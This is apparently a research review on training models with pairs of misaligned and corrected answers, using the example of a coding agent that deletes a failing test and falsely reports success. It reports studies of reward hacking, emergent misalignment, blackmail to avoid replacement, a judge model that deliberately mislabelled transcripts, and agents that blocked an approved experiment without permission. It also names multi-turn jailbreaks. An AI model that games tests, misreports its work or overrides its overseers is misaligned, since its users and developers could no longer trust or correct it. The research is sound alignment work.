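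They came closer to such a comparison with two richer traits, concern for animals and a desire for self-preservation. One set of answers gave trait-specific reasons, while another made similar practical recommendations but replaced many of those reasons with ordinary ones. In both cases, training on the first set produced a stronger trait. The self-preservation result suggests that reasons can spread an unwanted trait as effectively as a good one. If a reviser writes that the agent should keep the failing test "because someone may be checking", the action is correct, but the target model may learn to behave well only when observed.

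The target model, Qwen3.5-4B, acquired stronger traits when GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers than when it rewrote them itself, but it scored lower on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the GPQA score, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little damage as the target's own. A reviser whose writing resembles the target's therefore seems safer, even when a stronger model is available.

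De la Fuente and Conmy found a partial remedy in a different experiment, where Qwen3-32B trained on answers written by Claude. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions recovered most of the lost ability and kept misalignment low. Adding them afterwards also restored ability, but weakened the effect of the alignment training. Claude's answers to the same questions didn't restore the lost ability.

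### Training close to the test

A dataset that resembles the test can produce an excellent score without fixing the wider problem. Kutasov and colleagues ran their models through a broader automated assessment, in which another model simulates many kinds of situation and looks for misbehaviour. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score. It beat the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, even though the model trained on 85 million tokens had done equally well on the original test.

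The second comparison is between two released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so the first comparison is stronger evidence.

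Training on examples close to a test also makes the test less informative. A low blackmail rate in Sonnet 4.5 could mean that the model has better values or that it recognises this kind of scenario, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. If a developer trains the coding agent on 10,000 pairs about deleted tests, measuring how often it deletes tests would be less informative than measuring something the pairs never mention, such as whether it admits that it left files unread.

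Kutasov and colleagues think direct training makes sense for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak. But an agent that deletes tests might have a narrow bad habit or a general willingness to mislead users. The developer may not know which until after training on something else.

Variety in the format of the training data also helped. In one experiment, researchers added tool descriptions and more complex system prompts to ordinary chats used in reinforcement learning. The requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use in answering them, but misalignment in the agent tests fell faster during training.

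### The same corrections can teach different lessons

Even perfect corrections may not show a model which principle they illustrate. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different synthetic documents about their intended values, then on identical chats in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents explained the cheese preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other as a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

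A set of date-program corrections is similarly ambiguous. The agent could learn that users need accurate reports, that it must never edit a test file, or that it should always admit to at least one failure, since all three lessons fit the examples. Including a reason in the corrected version helps rule out the wrong lessons. Model spec midtraining supplies such reasons before the model sees any corrections. It adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on documents that discuss its model spec, a description of how it should behave and why.

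Li and colleagues tested this on agents that could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid replacement. The fine-tuning data contained only simple conversations, without tools:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misalignment | Qwen3-32B misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on answers with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

SFT alone needed 10 to 60 times as many examples to match midtraining followed by SFT, depending on the model and on whether the examples included reasoning. With enough data, though, SFT with reasoning matched this on Qwen3-32B, as both methods brought misalignment close to zero. The advantage of midtraining may therefore shrink for developers with very large datasets.

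They also compared a spec containing five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that divided them into more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misalignment, but explanations did more to prevent the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify causing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reinterpretations fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. A coding agent could do the same by deciding that "protect the user's tests" doesn't cover a test that looks obsolete. This is harder if the rule also explains why users need to know about failing tests.

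In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors said that the agent experiments used models that had already been through instruction training. The method normally comes before that stage, so these results don't show how well it would work there. Kutasov and colleagues used similar documents, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, on a model without chat training, and cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

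### A contrast between whole datasets

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, contrasted two datasets instead of two answers. They wanted a small add-on that could make an existing model harder to misuse. At first they trained on refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, and found that the resulting defences generalised poorly to attacks outside the training data. They don't give figures or say that the two kinds of example shared prompts, so this is weak evidence against contrastive pairs.

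They then adapted the difficult-advice pipeline. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on Anthropic's constitution, mostly stories about AI characters, with some advice conversations. It wrote a similar number based on a made-up handbook about careful work, which covered topics such as thoroughness and mistakes but not ethics. None of the documents included a harmful request or a jailbreak.

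Lowet and Kurzeja trained a separate low-rank adapter on each dataset. An adapter of this kind leaves the model's original weights $W$ alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$. They then subtracted the control adapter $K$ from the constitution adapter $C$:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K)$$

Both datasets came from the same model and pipeline, so both adapters should pick up that model's style and formatting habits. Subtraction removes much of what the adapters share and leaves more of what is specific to the constitution. Shared opening tokens cancel similarly in DPO, although here the cancellation happens after training. A developer can also change the strength $\alpha$ while the model is in use, and so could raise it for a suspicious user.

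The biggest gains were against attacks that develop over many turns, such as Crescendo and ActorAttack, which gradually lead a conversation towards a harmful goal. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B, with adapter results averaged over three training runs.

| Defence | Crescendo succeeds | ActorAttack succeeds | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 95% | 46% |
| Summary of the constitution in the prompt | 99% | 92% | 45% |
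| Control adapter | 98% | 89% | 39% |
| Constitution adapter | 89% | 77% | 21% |
| Constitution minus control | 75% | 59% | 25% |

On average, the constitution adapter reduced successful attacks by about 15 percentage points, and subtraction reduced them by about 30. Both attacks still worked more than half the time, and the model solved only about half as many coding tasks. A version that steered the model's activations gave similar protection on average and lost about 8 points on coding instead of 21.

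These defences also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. The increase varied a lot between training runs. On XSTest, subtracting the adapter raised refusals by 7 points in one run and 35 in another.

The control data contained nothing harmful, yet the control adapter made three of four fixed jailbreaks more successful. The success rate of one, a pair of templates that tell the model to reverse its refusals, rose from 56% to about 96%. Other researchers have found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. A developer who trains on corrections should therefore also train a copy of the model on ordinary data from the same generator for comparison. Otherwise, damage from the training itself could hide some of the benefit of the corrections.

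So subtraction might work simply because the control adapter is harmful and removing it helps. Lowet and Kurzeja tested this by applying the control adapter in reverse, without the constitution adapter. That also weakened the model's defences, so subtraction more likely works by cancelling shared style.

However, subtraction compares different topics as well as different values, because the control documents covered subjects such as gardening and home repair and avoided conflicts between people. Subtraction also had little to add in a test where the model could leak embarrassing information, since the constitution adapter alone cut leaking from 39% to about 2%.

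All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the effects were smaller and less consistent outside the Qwen model. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attackers who can see and optimise against the adapter, or compare it with training all of a model's weights. They did not train on matched pairs, so it is unclear whether contrasting datasets works better than contrasting answers.

### What carries over and what doesn't

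Other evidence suggests that good behaviour can spread across subjects without contrastive pairs. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%. This is encouraging for the date program, since the health conversations had nothing to do with software tests.

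It is less certain whether such changes last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents and good SFT data survived later reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless, so it was not a hard test. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training Li and colleagues' Qwen3-32B models on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, the model given only SFT lost 88% of its improvement in alignment, while the one also given midtraining lost 39%. They ran this experiment only once for each model.

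Anthropic has applied these methods to every production Claude model since Opus 4.5, but these models also show new failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave several of them the role of a research agent that objects to an approved experiment. Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.5 did so in 8, though both told the team.

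In another scenario, a Claude model judged whether a different model had followed its instructions. In the transcripts, the model being judged refused on ethical grounds to help with things such as mass surveillance. When Opus 4.8 was told that a "non-compliant" label would train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the consequence was reversed, it did so only 3% of the time. A judge like this could mislabel training pairs if it disagreed with the correction.

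The models had ethical motives in these failures, so training a model to reason about ethics might also give it reasons to overrule people. Nobody has tested this. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and chose transcripts involving values that Claude models tend to hold, so the rates aren't estimates of how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, corrected versions should probably show the agent objecting openly and then leaving the decision to the user, as in the most effective system prompt.

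Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a small number of scenarios, mainly on small and medium-sized Claude models, and that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Other companies may get different results with different models and training systems. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

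That last limit matters most for the coding agent. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes training a model on 80 real tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic found that alignment training can substantially reduce such behaviour, but the company still had to repair or remove flawed tasks. If reinforcement learning rewards the agent whenever the remaining tests pass, it will keep rewarding the deletion of the 29 February test, however well the corrected versions explain why that is wrong.

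## What a model learns from seeing the misaligned version

To make pairs for the coding agent, a developer has to produce many transcripts in which an agent deletes a failing test and reports success. Whether these transcripts do harm depends on how the training uses them:

| Use of the misaligned version | Effect of training |
|---|---|
| Rejected answer | Makes the deletion less likely relative to the corrected version |
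| Masked context | Lets the model read the deletion without training it to write one |
| Imitated target | Makes the deletion more likely |
| Event described in a document | Makes text about such deletions more likely, which may change how the model expects an AI to behave |

The clearest evidence that misaligned examples harm a model comes from training it to imitate them. Preference training can make other bad answers more likely, but it never trains the model to reproduce the rejected one.

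### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell to 47.4%. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour.

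Two control models in the original experiment stayed aligned. One was trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other was trained on the insecure answers, but with requests in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Both insecure datasets contained the same flawed code, so the misalignment depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

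Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used data even closer to contrastive pairs. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight further subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, but training on the correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obvious ones, so a more realistic misaligned version is no safer to imitate. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect.

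The size of the effect varies a lot. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying almost fully coherent. Tennant, Timm and colleagues measured only about 6% in a small replication with GPT-4o, based on a single training run (*Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations*).

Misalignment also spreads more easily across topics than across tasks. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) wrote aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts for three topics and four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Models trained to imitate the misaligned answers misbehaved most when the task stayed the same, even if the topic changed. This suggests that an agent trained to write false test reports might be more likely to write false reports about other things than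 to give bad programming advice.

### Why a narrow fault spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into often interpretable features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss by making the bad answers in the training data more likely, but it also leads the model to adopt the rest of that character's behaviour.

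OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) reports that training on bad advice also weakens features linked to the model's usual helpful manner. Restoring the most important of these features brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced the harmful features in open models to web text about villains and domination.

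Training on false but harmless answers can also make a model misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and Venkatesh (2026) trained models on such answers about subjects such as cooking and sport. The more strongly a model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. The trained model stated the wrong answers but still gave the true ones more probability in multiple-choice questions. This may be compatible with the account based on characters, since a model that asserts what it believes to be false is behaving like a liar.

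If so, a careless corrected version could do harm too. Suppose a reviser makes up a test result, and the target model can tell from the code that the result is wrong. SFT on that record would train the target to say something it believes to be false, even though the example is meant to teach honesty.

### Retraining on the corrected version

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least by ordinary measures. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on secure code instead. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a score of 0.5%, but the model retrained on secure code wrote less insecure code afterwards. Askin and colleagues found that training on aligned answers for almost any combination of topic and task brought misalignment close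 to zero.

What the retraining teaches is less clear. Tennant and colleagues realigned a Llama model with questions and answers based on optimistic essays about AI. A commenter pointed out that they hadn't tried text unrelated to AI, so the model might simply have forgotten its earlier training. Health advice also repaired damage from insecure code, perhaps because any ordinary good answers restore the assistant's usual behaviour without teaching the model what was wrong with the bad ones.

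Standard tests can also miss misalignment that remains after further training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in ordinary tests. When the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with zero for a model not trained on that data.

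Mixing the good and bad examples left much more misalignment behind. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations, its misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% in ordinary tests but reached 22.3% with the Python prompt. Another experiment trained GPT-4o on 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

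A developer who used SFT on both halves of each pair, without labelling which was which, would create this kind of mixture. The honest reports wouldn't cancel out the false ones, and the agent might learn to cheat in whatever circumstances the false reports had in common.

### Hiding the misaligned version from the loss

Recovery training masks the bad text so that the model doesn't learn to imitate it. *AskToAct* (2025) describes this for a model that uses tools, with special markers around each error so that the training software can leave it out of the loss.

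Training a model on errors followed by corrections does seem to teach it to correct itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that this training reduced a model's tendency to overlook its own errors by 76%. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers that start off topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly, computing the loss only on the correction. With more of this data, the model tried to correct itself more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed. The coding agent could similarly learn to write "I shouldn't have deleted that test" without learning to restore the file.

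Masking also leaves the bad text in context, so every later prediction still depends on it. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) replaced some tokens in pretraining text with predictable wrong ones and found that masking the loss on those tokens undid none of the damage. Keeping the loss but labelling each wrong token undid about 40% of it, presumably because the model could then discount those tokens when predicting later ones.

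When a mistake is masked from the loss, the model still sees it and learns to produce the text that follows. This is useful in a recovery example, where the model should learn what to do after a mistake, but it becomes a problem if the transcript carries on as though nothing were wrong. For example, if an agent deletes the test for 29 February and then reports "All tests pass", masking only the deletion trains the model to cover it up. The mask should therefore extend until the agent starts to put things right.

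### Documents about aligned and misaligned AIs

Training data can also describe misbehaviour without presenting it as an answer for the model to copy. Pretraining data, for example, contains plenty of fiction and research about dangerous AIs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether such text makes models behave worse.

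The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant an aligned and a misaligned action. One question is whether an AI designing its successor should make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, language models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, in forms such as news articles, lectures and film plots. The AI takes the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in the other. Documents in both sets discuss why the AI didn't choose the alternative. The two sets therefore contrast aligned and misaligned behaviour on a very large scale, although each of the models below trained on only one set or on neither.

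The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training data. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any chat training:

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned documents | 9% | 6% |

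The aligned documents had a large effect and the misaligned ones had a small effect. After training on the misaligned documents, the model chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, which is weak evidence of a bad disposition because choosing at random would give 50%. The rate on held-out questions didn't change. Removing most discussion of AI helped much less than adding good examples. The aligned documents often show the AI considering the bad action before rejecting it, so including the misaligned option in a document doesn't necessarily do harm.

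The benefit persisted after SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model given aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model given ordinary text. After the same training, the model given misaligned documents also did better than the one given ordinary text. Adding the aligned documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout. General test scores fell by two to four points, and the documents did not protect against emergent misalignment.

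### OpenAI's test on a larger model

The held-out questions had the same format as the others, and an AI wrote all of them from texts about AI safety. Results on them are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave in real work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tried the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model from 2025. One copy trained on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on subjects such as maths and coding, with no safety training.

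The three models ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues, but the differences were smaller. The two sets of documents had similar effects on chat tests less closely related to them, with two exceptions. The model given aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one given misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both models did at least as well as the copy without documents. All three had about the same average scores on agent tasks, including impossible coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating.

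This is discouraging for the date program, because the impossible coding problems are its closest match. The researchers suggest that reading about AI misbehaviour of either kind may make the subject more prominent to the model, which could help later training. They also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that other kinds of document might work better. Kutasov and colleagues did reduce blackmail with documents about a constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, so the content of the documents may matter as much as when in training a model reads them.

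### Whether models will recognise the documents as fabricated

The blog post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that capable models may recognise that synthetic documents are made up. Other training data mentions a real event or popular novel, but not the invented stories. A model that noticed this might conclude that its developers had tried to deceive it, and identify with stories about children who rebel against controlling parents.

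The post's author calls this speculative, and commenters gave reasons to doubt it. The model would need to understand its own situation during pretraining, or recall the documents in detail later. One commenter cited a study in which describing a document's source as reliable or unreliable made little difference to what models learned from it. The author replied that the same study found that implanted beliefs were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world, and used about 20 million tokens, compared with the 11 billion that Tice and colleagues generated. Developers can lower the risk with little effort by saying in the documents that the stories are synthetic and what they are for.

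Documents that show bad behaviour and then condemn it have a more immediate problem. *negation neglect* is an online discussion of models that fail to learn negations in their training documents. If a model can miss a statement that a claim is false, it might also miss a closing statement that the agent was wrong to delete the test. It seems safer to write a document in which the agent considers deleting the test and decides against it.

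### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) created corrected versions of harmful web pages. The researchers scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite mildly and moderately harmful pages to explain the subject and its dangers. For example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The worst pages became dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then articles about the ethics of the case.

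They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this data. After safety training, all the models resisted harmful requests well. The researchers then fine-tuned each one on school maths problems, which can weaken safety training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
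| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages plus rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus ethical articles | 20.0% |

Deleting all the harmful text made the model less safe, but Tice and colleagues made theirs safer by removing discussion of AI. These results don't necessarily conflict. Tice and colleagues removed about 9% of their data, all on one subject, and tested choices made by AIs. Keeping only the safest pages removes material on many sensitive subjects, so the model may not learn to recognise a harmful request.

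Maini and colleagues also tried marking harmful text with a special tag during pretraining. Software can then avoid continuations that make the tag likely when the model writes. With this method, harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time, compared with about 30% when the tag appeared only in fine-tuning. Like the labels on corrupted tokens, the tag lets a model learn from bad text while keeping it separate from good text.

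### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting separates them with an instruction in ordinary language. During training, each bad example comes with a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour. The developer leaves the prompt out when the model is in use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already made Spanish answers likely, so training did less to change the model's usual language.

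The SFT loss suggests how this works. Training pushes up a token roughly in proportion to one minus its current probability. Suppose the coding agent normally gives the first token of a deletion command a probability of 0.05, but an instruction to delete failing tests raises it to 0.9. The push is then proportional to 0.1 instead of 0.95. The example changes the model less, and part of the change may apply only when the instruction is present.

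Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including one of insecure code. For the insecure code, a more specific instruction, which told the model that its code often contains a subtle error, also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention the error failed. Models trained with the general instruction still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, so a training instruction meant to stop an agent from deleting tests would probably have to mention deleting tests.

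Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on a similar fault in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. They trained Qwen-2-7B entirely on programs that returned the expected value for one visible test and failed on other inputs. When the training prompts included an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", the trained model cheated less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training.

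In most of the experiments, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also worked better in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Developers can therefore choose an instruction by testing it on the model beforehand, but this fails if the model ignores or refuses the instruction, which *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports happened often. Small changes in wording also mattered. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's answer was correct reduced its habit of agreeing with wrong answers, but "respond as if" worked much less well.

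After inoculation, some prompts can still trigger the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" while training GPT-4.1 on data that would otherwise make it identify as Hitler. Without a system prompt, most of the trained models identified as Hitler in 1% of answers or fewer, compared with 31% without inoculation. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in some models. Training on a model's own answers weakened such effects but didn't reliably remove them.

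Later studies have tried to predict or contain these cues. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to bring the behaviour back if it produced internal activity similar to the training instruction's. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested a remedy that trains the model on its own good answers with the instruction restored.

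O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, replaced the instruction with an invented token. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave when this token is present and behave well otherwise. After fine-tuning on risky advice with the token, the model gave risky advice in 21% of tests without it, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. The rate of broader misalignment was 17%, compared with 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better overall, similar prompts could bring the behaviour back, and the results didn't carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model.

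### Keeping, masking or discarding the bad half

Inoculation is most useful when a developer can't remove the bad behaviour from the training data, as when reinforcement learning accidentally rewards deleting tests. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation in its production reinforcement learning. A developer with contrastive pairs rarely needs inoculation for supervised fine-tuning, because the corrected version teaches the same file handling and debugging without deleting tests.

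For SFT, the simplest choice is to discard the misaligned version. If the agent still cheats, the developer can use that version as a rejected answer, or as masked context when the agent needs practice at undoing a mistake. The experiments on emergent misalignment don't show whether either use is safe, because they all trained models towards the bad behaviour.

A useful experiment would train copies of one agent on the same date-program pairs, varying only whether training discards, masks, rejects or inoculates against the deletion. The tests should include prompts that resemble the bad transcripts, such as "Make the test suite pass" when one test keeps failing, and requests unrelated to code. An agent that behaves well only on the unrelated requests may have learned to cheat in situations like those in the bad transcripts.

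## How pairs are checked before and after training

A mislabelled pair teaches the target model the opposite of what the developer wants, and even a dataset of correctly labelled pairs can teach something nobody intended. Developers therefore need to check each pair, the dataset as a whole and the trained model.

### Checking a single pair

For each pair, a developer needs to know whether the misaligned version is unacceptable, whether the corrected version is acceptable, and whether they differ in any other way.

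Fixed rules are the easiest check to run. In the date-program example, software can look for the 29 February test at the end of the transcript, rerun the suite and compare the result with the agent's report. But rules catch only the faults that someone thought of. A rule about deleted tests would miss an agent that kept the test but marked it to be skipped.

For faults that take judgement to detect, the developer can ask a judge model the same question about each half of the pair separately, such as "Does the report give the user a false picture of the program?" The pair passes only if the judge answers yes for the misaligned version and no for the corrected one. This test is stricter than asking which half is better, because one of two bad answers can still be better than the other. Castricato and colleagues' filters for forbidden topics worked on the same principle.

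Many developers use scores to check pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling several answers to each prompt, having a judge score them, and pairing the highest with the lowest. For safety data, the best answer had to score above 3 and beat the worst by at least 1 point. For helpfulness data, it had to score above 6 and win by at least 2 points. The developers also dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. None of these rules sets a maximum score for the rejected answer, so both answers in a pair could be acceptable.

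Edit distance helps detect irrelevant differences between the two halves of a pair. If a reviser was asked to fix one sentence and changed half the transcript, the distance will be suspiciously large. But a small distance doesn't show that the edit removed the fault, since changing "11 of 12" to "10 of 12" is as small an edit as a real correction. A developer can have a model list every difference between the halves and reject pairs with differences unrelated to the fault.

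### How many bad pairs get through

Suppose a reviser produces 1,000 corrected versions and 10% of them still contain the fault. A judge catches 80% of these failures but also wrongly rejects 5% of the good pairs:

| | Before filtering | Rejected | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault still present | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Good pairs | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 875 |

Of the pairs that survive, 20 in 875 are wrong, or 2.3%. More than a third of the discarded pairs were good. In general, if a share $q$ of revisions fail, the judge catches a share $s$ of the failures and it wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the good pairs, then the share of bad pairs among those kept is

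$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)(1-f)}$$

The share of pairs still wrong after checking depends heavily on the reviser's quality. In Delage and colleagues' experiment, 29.5% of Mistral 7B's revisions were still harmful after four rounds. The same judge would leave 8.1% of those pairs wrong.

A second judge with the same accuracy would cut the 2.3% to about 0.5%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. If both judges overlook skipped tests, they will pass the same bad pairs. Rerunning the original judge on the surviving pairs can't show how many are wrong, because it already accepted them.

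A human audit can find bad pairs that the judge misses, if the sample is large enough. When 2.3% of pairs are bad, a random sample of 50 has a 31% chance of containing none of them, while a sample of 200 has about a 1% chance. If an auditor reads 300 pairs and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. The auditor should also read some rejected pairs, since a judge that rejects every hard case leaves only easy ones to train the target model on.

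### Weighting doubtful pairs

Instead of discarding doubtful pairs, a developer can give them less influence. Gallego (2024), in *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs*, proposed a way to do this called rDPO. An open model, Mixtral, answered each prompt, criticised its answer and revised it. A scoring model then gave the revision a score $s^+$ and the draft a score $s^-$, from which Gallego computed the probability $\tau$ that the revision was really better. The loss for one pair is

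$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = -\big[\tau \log \hat p + (1-\tau)\log(1-\hat p)\big], \qquad \hat p = \sigma(\hat r^+ - \hat r^-)$$

where $\hat r^+$ and $\hat r^-$ are DPO's implicit rewards for the revision and the draft. With $\tau = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. With a lower value, training stops pushing once $\hat p$ reaches $\tau$. If the revision scores 4 and the draft 1, then $\tau = s^+/(s^+ + s^-) = 0.8$, and the push ends when the margin between the implicit rewards reaches 1.39.

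In the safety experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each answer safe (1) or unsafe (0), and about 18% of the revisions failed. These are the average safety scores of the trained models:

| Training | OpenHermes 7B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| SFT on the revisions | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| SFT on filtered revisions | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| DPO on all pairs | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| rDPO | 0.98 | 0.96 |

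Filtering helped SFT much more than weighting helped DPO. That makes sense, because SFT trains the model to copy a failed revision, while DPO only trains it to rank that revision above the draft. Gallego didn't try DPO on filtered pairs, so the experiment can't show whether weighting failed revisions is better than removing them.

Yes-or-no scores also cause a problem when a revision fails. The revision and the unsafe draft both score 0, so the formula for $\tau$ divides zero by zero. Gallego's alternative sets $\tau$ to 1 if the revision scores higher and to 0 otherwise, so a failed revision trains the model to prefer the draft. Setting $\tau$ to 0.5 in this case would be more sensible, since it treats the pair as a tie, like the neutral pairs that Srivastava and colleagues used.

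### What judges get wrong

All of these filters depend on the judge. The largest recent comparison of judges, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), covers about 541,000 judgements from 21 models on three benchmarks.

Position bias can be measured by showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders and recording how far its rate of choosing the first answer strays from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen chose one of the two positions 69% of the time. If a pipeline always showed such a judge the corrected version in the favoured position, the judge would approve many failed revisions. Swapping the order and keeping only consistent verdicts removes most of this risk. Asking the same question again doesn't, because Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly repeatable answers and were still strongly biased.

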